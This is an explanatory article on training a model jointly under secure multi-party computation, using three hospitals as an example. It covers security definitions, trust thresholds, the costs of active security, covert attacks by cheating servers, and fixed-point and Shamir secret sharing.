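# Training a model jointly under secure multi-party computation, and what stays exposed at inference time

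## What joint training needs and what the cryptography promises

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs while learning nothing beyond the function's output. The parties can be companies, ministries or hospitals, and the function can range from a sum to a complete machine-learning job. In joint training, the inputs are the parties' records and the output is a model trained on all of them.

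### Three hospitals and one model

Suppose three hospitals want a model that uses a patient's age, blood values and history to estimate the chance that a tumour has spread. Each has a few thousand suitable records, but a model built from one hospital's records alone will reflect that hospital's patients and habits. Pooling would help because data from several institutions covers more varied patients and clinical practice, and provides the larger samples needed for work on rare diseases (*Privacy-Preserving Framework for Multi-Institutional Medical Time-Series Analysis via Homomorphic Encryption*). The obstacles are the HIPAA Privacy Rule in the United States, the GDPR in the European Union, and the fines and lost reputation that follow a breach.

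Hospitals are commonly required to keep patient data in their own custody, according to *A Privacy-Preserving Log-Rank Test for the Kaplan-Meier Estimator With Secure Multiparty Computation*. Asking patients for consent only partly helps, since hospitals often ask before they know which partners they will want to work with.

Hospitals have already tried MPC on problems of this kind. Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation*, report a pilot between university hospitals in Munich and Rome. In the Netherlands, the national registry of weight-loss surgery could not tell when two hospitals had operated on the same patient, because Dutch rules forbid exchanging identifiers such as social security numbers for medical research. *Hospital Transfer Between Primary and Secondary Metabolic Bariatric Surgery in The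 Netherlands* describes how researchers used MPC to link those records. Linking and counting patients takes far less computation than training a model, so the Dutch study is evidence that hospitals will accept MPC but provides little evidence about whether training is feasible.

### Gradient descent, and the two stages of a model's life

Nearly all training of the kind discussed here uses gradient descent, which is a loop of four steps. Logistic regression, one of the simplest useful models, shows them well. It holds one number, a weight, for each feature of a patient. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability p. The record also contains the true outcome y, which is 1 if the tumour spread and 0 if it did not, and the error is p − y. The gradient gives,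 for each weight, the rate at which a measure of the model's error would grow if that weight rose. For logistic regression it is (p − y) · x, where x is the patient's list of features. The update then moves the weights w a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · (p − y) · x

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a patient with features (1, 2) had a tumour that spread, and the model's weights are (0.5, −0.25). The weighted sum is 0, so p is 0.5 and the error is −0.5. The gradient is (−0.5, −1), so with η = 0.1 the new weights are (0.55, −0.15). The model now predicts about 0.56 for the same patient, slightly closer to the correct value of 1.

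In practice, the program averages the gradient over a small batch of records before each update and goes through the whole dataset several times. *Privacy and Trust Redefined in Federated Machine Learning* (Papadopoulos, Abramson and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype with three hospitals and a researcher, much like the running case. It used batches of eight records, a learning rate of 0.01 and ten passes through the data. A neural network has many layers of weights and needs more arithmetic to find its gradient, but the loop is the same.

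Each gradient in this loop depends on the current weights, so the hospitals cannot train separately and combine their results only at the end. They have to combine results at every step, or at least every few steps. The gradient from a single record is that patient's features multiplied by one number, so a hospital that keeps its records private but shares gradients in the clear may still reveal much of what the records contain.

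Once training ends, the weights are fixed and the model is used for inference. For example, a doctor enters a new patient's features and gets a prediction back. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes uses of MPC at both stages. In training, the inputs are the parties' datasets. In secure inference, the model's owner supplies the weights, the client supplies a query, and only the client receives the prediction. The two computations are protected separately, so a project can use MPC for training but not for inference.

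### The trusted party that does not exist

If the three hospitals all completely trusted one outside party, they would not need cryptography. They would give it their records, and it would train the model alone, return it and forget everything else. The standard definition of MPC security compares a real protocol, in which the parties only exchange messages with each other, to this ideal arrangement. The protocol is secure if anything an attacker can do in the real run is also possible in the ideal one.

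Evans and colleagues use a trusted party as the benchmark for security instead of listing what an attacker must not be able to do, such as learn another hospital's records or choose its own input after seeing someone else's. They reject the list because nobody can tell when it is complete.

The idea of a view turns this comparison into a precise test. A party's view consists of its own input, the random numbers it drew, and every message it received during the run. If several parties collude, they pool their views. A simulator is a program that gets only the colluders' inputs and outputs and must produce a fake version of their pooled view. If no efficient procedure can tell the fake view from the real one, the colluders learned nothing more from the messages, because they could have generated similar ones from their inputs and outputs alone. The protocol passes the test if one simulator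 succeeds for every permitted group of colluders and every possible set of inputs.

In a real system, "cannot tell" depends on two settings. The first covers attacks that an adversary can run on its own computers for as long as it likes, such as breaking an encryption key. Designers usually set it at 128 or 256 bits. The second covers attacks that get only one try during the run, and designers usually set it at 40 or 80 bits. At 40 bits, such an attack has about a one in a trillion chance of succeeding.

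This definition lets the hospitals discuss the whole project as if the trusted party existed, and bring in cryptographers afterwards to replace it. If a hospital would be unhappy with what the trusted party hands back, no protocol will fix that.

In the designs that matter most here, a set of computers working on shares replaces the trusted party. A share is one of several random-looking pieces of a value, which can be restored by combining enough of them. Someone with too few shares learns nothing about the value, so every candidate remains exactly as likely as before. Cutting a ten-digit patient number into two halves doesn't meet this standard, because anyone holding one half has narrowed ten billion candidates to a hundred thousand. The hospitals split their records into shares and the computers run the training loop on them, so predictions, errors, gradients and weights all exist only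 as shares until someone decides to open a result.

Different parties must also control the computers, because a party that holds every share of a value can reconstruct it. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a 2026 review of privacy technology in medicine, illustrates the method with a diagram in which hospitals send their shares to one central server, which, taken literally, would remove this protection.

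### Parties that watch and parties that cheat

The view-and-simulator test in the form just given covers a passive, or semi-honest, adversary, which is a corrupted party that follows the protocol but studies everything it sees. Evans and colleagues give two reasons to take this adversary seriously. First, passive security is hard to achieve and often serves as the base for stronger protocols. Second, participants are often honest today but cannot promise that nobody will break into their stored files later. Most work on training also assumes a passive adversary. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of private neural-network training by Khan, Budzys and colleagues, covers 17 MPC systems and notes that the techniques it compares operate mainly under this assumption.

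An active, or malicious, adversary may deviate arbitrarily from the protocol. For example, it can send a malformed share to try to distort the model or provoke a reply that leaks information. The security definition therefore has to cover the results that honest parties receive as well as what the cheater learns. Many protocols provide slightly less than the ideal guarantee, because they allow a cheater to take its own output and halt the run before the others get theirs.

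Even full active security does not prevent a corrupted party from supplying false data. The party can feed in whatever it wants, so its "true" input has no clear meaning, and the simulator is free to choose that input. A hospital that trains on invented records breaks no rule of the protocol, because it could have sent the same records to the trusted party, who would have used them.

### Where the protocols came from

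Protocols that pass this test have existed since the 1980s. They build on secret sharing, the splitting of a value into shares, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented in 1979. Andrew Yao introduced secure computation in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that any number of parties can securely compute any function, even against active adversaries. Soon afterwards two other groups got a similar result using only shares and private channels, without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard, provided that fewer than a third of the parties cheat. The first notable general-purpose system, Fairplay, did not appear until 2004, and it needed over seven seconds to find the median of two lists of ten numbers. Evans and colleagues wrote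 in 2018 that secure computation had become more than five orders of magnitude faster since then.

### Two guarantees, of which MPC gives one

Suppose two hospitals use a flawless protocol to compute the average of their death rates after some operation. The first hospital's rate is 4 per cent and the average is 5 per cent, so it can work out that the other hospital's rate is 6 per cent. The protocol has not failed, because a simulator given only the 4 and the 5 could also work out the 6. The security definition allows each party to learn whatever follows from its own input and the output, which here includes the other hospital's entire input.

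*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that those who process information cannot see it. Output privacy means that whoever receives the result cannot work backwards from it to the inputs. In the paper's analogy, an envelope provides input privacy by keeping the postal service from reading a letter. It does not limit what the recipient can deduce from the letter, so the writer has to do that by leaving things out.

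MPC protects the records well during the computation, but it doesn't limit what the result reveals about them. A trained model can reveal much more than an average, because it may hold thousands or millions of numbers, every one of them shaped by the records. In *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and the US standards institute NIST warn that trained models are vulnerable "even when the training process is completely protected". People who know the field still blur the distinction between protecting the training and protecting the model. The diagram in *Safeguarding biomedical AI* labels the computation's output a "privacy-preserving trained model", although the computation preserved privacy only until it produced the model.

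Output privacy needs a separate tool, and NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes differential privacy as the strongest known. It adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result by much. Meisingseth and Rechberger's *SoK* (2025) treats the goals of MPC and differential privacy as essentially orthogonal. It borrows a distinction from Beimel, Nissim and Omri, in which MPC addresses how to compute something privately and differential privacy addresses what can be privately computed.

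In 2021, Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote that MPC can protect against privacy attacks on the training procedure, but that "attacks during the testing phase are still viable", meaning attacks at inference time. They make this claim in a brief survey of defences near the start of their paper, without supporting experiments and without saying which attacks they have in mind. Their own prototype does not test it, because it passes the whole model from hospital to hospital over encrypted channels instead of using MPC. Part of the claim follows from the definition, since the trusted party would have handed over the same model. Experiments are needed to find out how much a particular model reveals and how hard an attacker has to work to extract it.

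Query answers can leak information about the training data even if the hospitals keep the finished model in shares and use secure inference, so that nobody holds the weights. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020) tested a similar arrangement in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*. They assumed perfect MPC during training and an attacker who was one of the participants, followed the protocol, and could only query the joint model and read its scores. The attacker trained 100 practice models on data resembling the pool to learn how the scores shift with the make-up of the training set. With fewer than a thousand queries to the real model, the attacker could then infer, with high accuracy, how a sensitive attribute such as sex was distributed in the other party's records. In many cases this worked even when the training data did not include the attribute, because other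 columns correlated with it. The attack reveals information about a hospital's patients as a group, not about individual patients.

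## Choosing who computes and whom to trust

No single organisation may hold every share of a value, so the three hospitals have to decide who will hold the shares. They also have to judge how many of those organisations might work against them, and whether a dishonest one would only try to learn the private data or would also tamper with the computation. These decisions determine how strong the guarantee is and much of the computation and communication that training requires.

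### Data owners or servers

The hospitals can compute among themselves, with each running one computer and holding one share of every value. They can also split their records into shares, send these to a few servers that other organisations run, and take no further part until the model is ready. Wagh, Gupta and Chandran (2019) built *SecureNN*, a system with three servers and any number of data owners, and used a group of hospitals as their example. The servers can also keep the finished model in shares and answer queries by secure inference.

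Every protocol has a collusion threshold, which is the largest number of computing parties that can pool what they see without breaking the guarantee. With two computing parties, the threshold can only be one, because together they hold every share. SecureNN uses three servers and also has a threshold of one, but its guarantee holds even if the corrupted server colludes with any number of data owners. If the three hospitals compute among themselves with a threshold of two, each hospital's records stay secret even if the other two collude. Outside servers can't give a hospital this protection, because a hospital that runs none of them has to trust that enough of the operators are honest.

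Computers under common control all count toward the threshold, however that control came about. If one administrator can log in to all three servers, or one cloud company hosts them, the hospitals in effect have a single computing party.

De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Demystifying the Multiverse of MPC Protocols*, note that delay and traffic often grow faster than the number of parties, and they advise using the smallest group that protects against the expected threat. They timed comparisons and sorting with three to eight parties, and the delay rose with the number of parties for every protocol. It rose steeply for one protocol whose checks for cheating require extra messages between each pair of parties, because three parties form three pairs and eight form 28. They add that the widely used software is mature mainly for two or three parties, with limited support for four.

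Handing the computation to a few servers avoids most of this growth. If fifty hospitals send shares to three servers, they need a three-party protocol instead of a fifty-party one, and a fifty-first hospital adds records without adding a party to the protocol. Protocols for larger groups are also becoming more efficient. Li, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings*, cut traffic by a factor of 3.6 to 6.1 compared with the best earlier system, though they measured only inference, not training.

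### Honest majorities, and what happens when a party disappears

A protocol assumes an honest majority if it is secure only while fewer than half of the computing parties are corrupted. Dishonest-majority protocols stay secure even when half or more are corrupted. Two-party computation always falls in the dishonest-majority setting, because a single corrupted party is half of the total. An honest majority allows simpler protocols with fewer rounds of messages. Wagh and colleagues note that tolerating two colluding servers out of three would require heavy public-key tools, which their design avoids.

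A high threshold also makes a job fragile. If any n − 1 of the n parties can pool their shares without learning anything, then the honest parties can't recover the model from their own shares after one computer fails. Training stops, and the partly trained model is lost unless somebody has a backup of the missing share.

If one of three servers fails and the threshold is one, the other two can restore the weights if the system uses a scheme such as replicated or Shamir sharing. SecureNN's scheme does not allow this, because only two of its servers hold shares of the data and the model. Even when the weights can be restored, the usual multiplication method needs all three servers, so training pauses until a replacement joins. With four servers, at most one of them corrupted, the servers hold enough duplicate information for some protocols to finish correctly when one server disappears or sends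 incorrect data.

*SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) presents a training system that redistributes shares when its membership changes. The prototype recovers from a failed machine in about eight seconds, but it relies on secure hardware as well as secret sharing.

Deliberate disruption is harder to handle than a crash. De Viti and colleagues explain that no protocol can guarantee everyone an output when most parties may be dishonest. Most actively secure protocols offer only a weaker guarantee, security with abort, under which a cheater can halt the run again and again. Some protocols at least expose one cheater each time they stop. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) gets around the limit by adding a third party that everyone trusts to follow the protocol. The n servers can then deliver a correct result even if up to n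 − 2 of them cheat.

### The dealer behind fast two-party systems

Many of the fastest two-party systems depend on a third party, called a trusted dealer, to supply what they need for multiplication. Parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, but to multiply shared numbers x and y they use up a multiplication triple, which consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product ab. The parties open x − a and y − b, meaning that they combine their shares to see these differences. The differences reveal nothing about x or y as long as nobody knows a or b, and each party uses them to compute its share of xy.

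A dealer can make the triples with very little computation by drawing a and b, multiplying them and handing out shares. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a (2+1)-party setting and uses it in a system that lets a buyer find out how much a seller's data would improve the buyer's model before paying for the data. The dealer works before any private data arrives, so it learns nothing unless it later colludes with one of the other parties. Suppose the parties open x − a and see 13. If the dealer tells one of them that a was 29, that party knows that x is 42.

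A two-party system with a dealer needs much the same trust as three servers with a threshold of one, because in both, no two of the three parties may collude. The dealer must usually also follow the protocol. Wang and colleagues protect against cheating by either computing party but assume that the dealer does not cheat, since an incorrect triple would produce an incorrect product.

Dealers can also become a bottleneck. Some two-party systems use function secret sharing, which splits a function, rather than a number, between the parties. It makes comparisons fast but needs large keys that work only once. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dealer has to supply 17.1 gigabytes of this material for one query to BERT-Base, a small language model. In the paper's model of an actively secure version, the dealer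 has to supply 37.6 gigabytes, and delivering it takes 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds that the query needs on a local network. Training would need fresh material at every step.

The parties can make the triples themselves instead of relying on the dealer. One method uses oblivious transfer, in which a receiver picks one of two messages without the sender learning which. Another uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the parties can compute ab without anyone seeing a or b. Newer methods called pseudorandom correlation generators expand short seeds into long lists of triples on each party's own machine, which reduces traffic but takes substantial computation. Xue and colleagues point out that none of these methods produces the keys for function secret sharing, which need a separate, resource-intensive protocol.

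Xue and colleagues instead put the dealer inside a protected hardware module in each server. In their model, this reduces the material sent in advance to under one megabyte per query. But the modules have access to the private inputs, so the hospitals would have to trust the hardware rather than an independent dealer.

Anyone comparing systems should check whether a published running time includes making the triples, often called the offline phase. Many papers report only the online phase, which is the work on the actual data. This makes a system that needs a dealer look as fast as one that has already replaced the dealer.

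### How a protocol catches cheaters

In a passively secure protocol, a party that adds 2 to its share of x changes x by 2, and nobody notices. Actively secure protocols often detect such changes with message authentication codes (MACs). The parties hold shares of a random key α that none of them knows. For every shared value x, they also hold shares of its MAC, α · x.

Suppose α is 7 and x is 5, so the tag, αx, is 35. A cheater who changes x to 7 must also raise the tag to 49 by adding 14, which is α times the change in x. Without knowing α, the cheater can only guess that amount. The parties check the tags before they reveal a result and stop if any tag doesn't match.

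The check needs an adjustment when the arithmetic works modulo a power of two, as it naturally does on computers. A cheater can then change x by half the modulus and leave the tag alone. This goes undetected half the time, because the correct change to the tag is zero whenever α is even. De Viti and colleagues describe the remedy of making every value and the key s bits longer, which reduces the chance of escape to about one in 2 to the power s.

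Tags don't help if the triples were wrong from the start. So when the parties make their own triples, they produce more than they need and use some to test the others, a step called sacrifice. Tags and sacrifice account for much of the overhead of active security, because every value gets longer, every operation has to update a tag as well as a value, and some of the triples are used up in testing.

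### What active security costs

The best-known figures for training come from Liu, Tjuawinata and colleagues (2020), in *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack*. They used SPDZ, a family of protocols that combines triples with MACs and tolerates n − 1 active cheaters among n parties. On three workstations, they trained two small neural networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and compared the running times with those of their own reimplementation of SecureNN, which is passively secure. For the simpler network, one pass through the data took 0.29 hours with SPDZ and 0.13 with SecureNN on a local network, and 3.99 and 1.48 hours on a simulated wide-area network. They summarise the overhead as roughly 2 times on the local network and 2.7 times on the wide-area one.

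Those ratios understate the overhead of active security. Liu and colleagues timed only the online phase and left out generating triples, a separate step that SecureNN does not need. Traffic also grew far more than time did, by a factor of about 76 for the simpler network and 43 for the larger one. However, the SPDZ version tolerates two corrupted servers out of three, while SecureNN tolerates one, so part of the overhead comes from the higher threshold rather than from active security.

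*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, though for a different task, proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. The same program ran under passive and active versions of a two-party protocol. The active version increased online time from 183 to 586 seconds, a factor of 3.2, and traffic by a factor of about 8.7. A specialised passive system with a dealer finished the same task in 4.3 seconds, so the choice of protocol mattered much more here than the step from passive to active.

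Xue and colleagues, again using a model calibrated on an earlier design, estimate that active security slows inference with their protected hardware by 2.5 to 3.5 times. For three servers, *The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries* (2024) reports that actively secure multiplication can be at least twice as slow as passively secure multiplication.

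In theory, active security can add almost no communication. Goyal and Song, in *Malicious Security Comes Free in Honest-Majority MPC*, showed that an honest majority can have active security with abort for the same communication per operation as the best passive protocol. Li and Song (2026), in *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ*, reached a similar result for n − 1 cheaters. Their protocol sends 4n numbers per multiplication, the same as the passive version. Earlier actively secure protocols sent at least 10n or needed an additional encryption scheme. The new protocol avoids tagging every value and checks the whole computation with a small amount of extra traffic. Both results measure communication and give little information about running time, so a project should not assume that active security adds no overhead until somebody has trained a model this way.

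Even passively secure training is slow enough to explain why many designers don't attempt active security. Wang and colleagues cite over 3.5 hours to train a network with only four main layers under a leading passive protocol. They wanted active security for much larger models, so they estimated the effect of training mathematically instead of training. Xie (2026), in *VeilTune*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large entirely under MPC, but trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a public model.

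Triples don't depend on the data, so the parties can ease the overhead by making them when the machines are idle. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026), which uses MPC to average models from a fleet of vehicles, proposes doing this preparation while the vehicles are out of use. The hospitals could do it at night. They can also measure the overhead before committing to it, because the software Keller describes in *MP-SPDZ* runs the same program under 30 protocol variants, covering honest and dishonest majorities and passive and active security.

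### The case for passive security

A passive protocol takes less computation, and the operators' reputations are another argument for using one. The likely operators are hospitals, universities and established companies, which would lose a great deal if their partners caught them cheating. A server that tampers with training can't see the values it is changing, so it will probably ruin the model, and the hospitals will notice when they test its accuracy. On this view, a passive protocol is enough because a rational operator would not risk cheating.

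Some passively secure protocols also protect privacy when a server departs from the protocol. Wagh and colleagues show that a single such server in SecureNN learns nothing about the data as long as it never sees the outputs, though it could still corrupt the model.

The reputational argument applies mainly to cheating by the organisation that runs the server. It is much weaker against an intruder or a disgruntled employee, who has no reputation at stake. It also depends on cheating leaving a visible trace, which researchers have now tested directly.

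### Cheating without being caught

*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) considers servers that train on data from outside clients. One server cheats, but it can't see the records, the weights or the gradients. It can only add a number of its choice to its own share whenever the servers multiply two shared numbers x and y, so that the result becomes xy plus that number. The other servers don't notice the change, because a share looks random either way. Nearly all passive protocols allow this kind of error.

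Blind additions can have precise effects because the attacker knows the structure of training. The servers compute the logistic-regression gradient, (p − y) · x, by multiplying the prediction error by the patient's features. The attacker can add any fixed list of numbers to this gradient. It can also add a large number to p just before the multiplication. The servers then multiply that number by x, so the update contains a greatly enlarged copy of features that the attacker never saw.

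Jagielski and colleagues ran these attacks in a simulator they wrote, not on a real MPC system. The simulator trains in the clear, uses the approximations that MPC systems use, and inserts errors only where a cheating server could. It uses ordinary floating-point numbers instead of the fixed-point numbers of real protocols. They tested logistic regression and small neural networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Purchase (shopping records), Texas (records of hospital stays) and US Census data. For the last three, they gave the attacker 20,000 records separate from the 20,000 used for training.

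In one experiment the attacker planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The trigger was a value of 1 in a record's first feature. The attacker trained a model on its own data, worked out which gradient would train the backdoor into that model, and added this gradient to the hidden one. On logistic regression the trigger worked at least 99.96 per cent of the time on all three datasets, and accuracy on normal records fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points on average. For neural networks the attacker needed a different method, taking over a single neuron, which also worked very often and lowered accuracy by at most 4 points. A hospital that checked only the model's accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack.

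The attacker could also make the model more vulnerable to membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in its training data. Membership inference works best on unusual records. By adding a large error to the prediction for one record, the attacker makes the model learn that record as if it were mislabelled, so an ordinary patient's record becomes unusual. Jagielski and colleagues found that, for logistic regression on the Texas data, this raised the share of true members identified from 3.0 to 76.0 per cent. Both figures are for an attack that wrongly identifies only 0.1 per cent of non-members as members.

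Texas was by far the worst case. For a neural network on that data, the rate rose from 0.8 to 46.6 per cent. For logistic regression, it reached only 4.8 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 4.5 per cent on Purchase. The attack could also be noticeable, because the neural network on Purchase lost 8 points of accuracy on average. The server can expose a particular patient only if it has the position of that patient's record in the training order.

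In the most damaging attack on privacy, the attacker multiplied the gradient of one image in the final batch by 10,000, which overwrote the weights with a copy of the image. After rescaling, the copy differed from the original by an average of 1.7 per cent of the brightness range for logistic regression and 3.6 per cent for a neural network. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the same as random guessing with ten classes, so everyone would see that something had gone wrong, but only after the attacker had the image.

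In another experiment, five simulated parties each contributed census records from one American state, and the attacker tried to reduce the model's accuracy for California. With a neural network, accuracy fell by 7.2 points for California and 2.7 points for the other states. A dishonest server could do the same to one hospital's patients, which might weaken that hospital's reason to join.

Jagielski and colleagues did not simulate the attacks on large models, so it is unclear how well the attacks would work on them. They also judged stealth only by accuracy, and more thorough testing might find a backdoor. But the central point does not depend on the simulator's details, because passive protocols permit these errors and the attacker needs nothing else. The privacy attacks also require access to the finished model or its predictions, so keeping both away from the servers would block those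 attacks, but not the backdoor.

As a partial defence, Jagielski and colleagues suggest using an actively secure protocol only for the step that turns scores into probabilities, which can take less than one per cent of the computing time. That would stop the attacks that enlarge gradients, including the membership attack, but not the ones that add a fixed list of numbers. They calculate that randomly checking one multiplication in 50,000 would almost certainly expose the fixed-list attack they ran on Fashion-MNIST, which altered about 1.5 million multiplications. However, they do not know how to build such a check, and an attacker could probably succeed by altering fewer multiplications.

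These results make a passive protocol hard to justify for a model that doctors will act on, if a server's operator or an intruder might gain from altering the model. Three servers with an honest majority and active security are a reasonable starting point for the hospitals, because active security adds the least overhead in that setting. If the hospitals can't agree on outside operators, they can run the computation themselves with a threshold of two, but training will be slower. Neither option stops a hospital from contributing poisoned records.

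Any of the arrangements below can use passive or active protocols.

| Arrangement | Trust assumption | If one computer drops out | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owners compute, threshold n − 1 | Each owner needs to trust only itself | Training stops | A few institutions with technical staff and no outsiders they all trust |
| Two parties without a dealer | The two do not collude | Training stops | Two organisations that each hold a private asset, such as data and a model |
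| Two parties with a dealer | No two of the three collude, and the dealer follows the protocol | Training stops, unless it is the dealer and it has already delivered its material | Fast inference, or valuing data before a sale, as in Wang and colleagues |
| Three servers, threshold one | No two servers collude | Training pauses or stops, depending on how the system splits values | Training for many data owners, as in Wagh and colleagues |
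| Four servers, threshold one | No two servers collude | Some protocols carry on | Long jobs and services that cannot afford an interruption |

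## Splitting training records into shares

Once the hospitals have chosen their servers, each hospital prepares its records on its own machines, where its staff can still see the data. It cleans the records, puts them in a common format, writes every entry as an integer, splits each integer into shares and sends the shares to different servers. After that, nobody can inspect a record for errors, so mistakes made before the split are hard to find.

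### Agreeing a format

The servers add and multiply whatever numbers arrive, so each column has to mean the same thing at every hospital. The hospitals therefore agree on the order of the features, the units, and the codes for categories and missing values. If one hospital records weight in pounds and the others use kilograms, training still runs, but the model is worse.

Gradient descent also works poorly when one feature runs from 0 to 1 and another runs into the thousands. The simplest remedy is to rescale with fixed public limits, such as dividing every age by 100. Rescaling by each feature's average and spread across all patients requires figures that no single hospital has. The servers can compute these figures on shares. They must then either open the figures, which reveals facts about the pooled patients, or rescale on shares too, which takes longer.

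In *Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation* (2022), the servers divide each record by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared features) after it has been split into shares. A hospital that holds complete records could do this before splitting them, with far less computation, but the other participants would have to trust that it had done so.

### Writing a decimal as an integer

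Sharing schemes work on integers, so a hospital uses fixed-point encoding, which multiplies each real number by a power of two and rounds the result. With 4 fractional bits, the multiplier is 16, and a feature value of 1.5 becomes 24. The modulus in this example is 65,536 (2^16), so counting restarts at 0 after 65,535. The upper half of the range represents negative numbers, so −0.75 becomes −12, which the hospital stores as 65,524.

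Neighbouring values are 1/16 apart, so 0.3 becomes 5, which stands for 0.3125. The range runs from −2,048 to just under 2,048. A reading of 3,000 for ferritin, a blood protein that stores iron, would become 48,000, and the servers would treat the reading as −1,096. The protocol does not flag this error, so the hospital has to check that its values fit the range before encoding them.

Real systems need many more bits. Zhou (2026), in *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training over Z2k via RMFE-Based Packing*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with different numbers of fractional bits. After 15 passes through the data, accuracy was 92.97 per cent in ordinary arithmetic, 91.78 per cent with 20 fractional bits, 80.11 per cent with 16 and 52.63 per cent with 13. Accuracy in the 16-bit run was 81.38 per cent after five passes and 69.91 per cent after ten, so the individual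 figures are unsteady, but the 13-bit run stayed near 55 per cent or below throughout.

The modulus must be much larger than the data values. Multiplying two encoded numbers doubles the fractional bits, and removing the extra bits may require spare room for random masks. For example, 1.5 with 4 fractional bits is encoded as 24, and 24 × 24 = 576, which encodes 2.25 with 8 fractional bits. Zhou allows 60 bits for values and another 40 for masking, and uses a modulus of 2^128.

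### Splitting one record between two servers

In additive sharing, the pieces add up to the value modulo the agreed number. To share 24 between servers A and B, the hospital draws a random integer from 0 to 65,535, say 50,000, and sends it to A. Server B gets 24 − 50,000, which is −49,976, or 15,560 after adding the modulus. The two shares add up to 65,560, which wraps round to 24. The hospital does the same for every entry in the record, including the outcome:

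| Entry | Scaled value | Encoded | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.5 | 24 | 50,000 | 15,560 |
| First blood value | −0.75 | 65,524 | 7,321 | 58,203 |
| Second blood value | 0.3 | 5 | 61,940 | 3,601 |
| Tumour spread (1 = yes) | 1 | 16 | 33,107 | 32,445 |

Server A learns nothing about the record from 50,000, because the hospital drew that number without looking at the record. Server B's number, 15,560, depends on the record but is equally likely for every possible entry. If the scaled age had been 3.0, which encodes as 48, a draw of 50,024 would also have given B 15,560, and that draw was as likely as 50,000. For each of the 65,536 possible entries, exactly one draw gives 15,560. B's share is therefore uniformly random whatever the patient's age, and no amount of computing power can extract the age from it.

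This argument holds only if the hospital draws a new random number for every entry. If it used 50,000 again for a second patient's age, server B could subtract one share from the other to get the exact difference between the two ages. The hospital must also encrypt its connection to each server, since anyone who intercepts both shares of an entry can add them to recover it.

In practice the draws usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking list. The data then stays secret only if nobody can break the generator, but the hospital can send server A the seed instead of the whole list, which roughly halves the upload. *Privacy Preserving PCA for Multiparty Modeling* (2020) extends the split to any number of parties by generating all the pieces but one and choosing the last to make the sum correct. This gives n parties a threshold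 of n − 1, so losing a single share makes the value unrecoverable.

### Sharing among three or more servers

With three servers, the hospital can use replicated sharing. It splits 24 into three pieces, for example 50,000, 30,000 and 51,096, which add up to twice the modulus plus 24. Server A gets the first and second pieces, B the second and third, and C the third and first. Each server lacks one random piece, so inspecting its own two reveals nothing about the value. Any two servers together hold all three pieces, so the value can still be recovered if one server is lost.

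Each server stores twice as much, but multiplication becomes easier because multiplying two shared values means multiplying every piece of one by every piece of the other, and for each pair some server already holds both pieces. *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (2026) splits gene-activity data into three pieces for three servers, and notes that schemes for two, four or more parties could be used instead.

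Replicated sharing suits only small groups of servers because the number of pieces grows quickly with the size of the group. It creates one piece for every set of servers that might collude and gives that piece to every server outside the set. With nine servers, of which up to four might collude, each value needs 126 pieces, and each server holds 70 of them.

Shamir sharing gives each server only one number per value, however many servers there are. For a threshold of one, the hospital draws a random straight line whose height at position 0 is the secret, and gives each server the height at a different position. The arithmetic usually uses a prime modulus, because restoring the secret involves division, which does not always work modulo a power of two. With a secret of 24, a slope of 40,000 and modulus 65,537, the line 24 + 40,000z gives the servers at positions z = 1, 2 and 3 the shares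 40,024, 14,487 and 54,487.

One point does not reveal the secret, because a line through it can have any height at position 0. Two points determine the line, and the secret is then twice A's share minus B's, which is 65,561 and wraps round to 24. A threshold of two needs a parabola, which three points determine. In general, a threshold of t needs a curve of degree t, and t + 1 shares to restore the value. Multiplying two shared values doubles the degree, so the standard method requires the threshold to be below half the number of servers. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (Heilmann, Althaus and colleagues, 2025) uses Shamir sharing because it lets any number of parties train together.

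Packed sharing puts several values into one share. The hospital draws a curve through one secret at position 0, another at −1, another at −2 and so on, then hands out points at positions 1, 2 and 3 as before. One operation on the shares then acts on all the secrets at once. This suits training because the servers do the same arithmetic for every patient in a batch.

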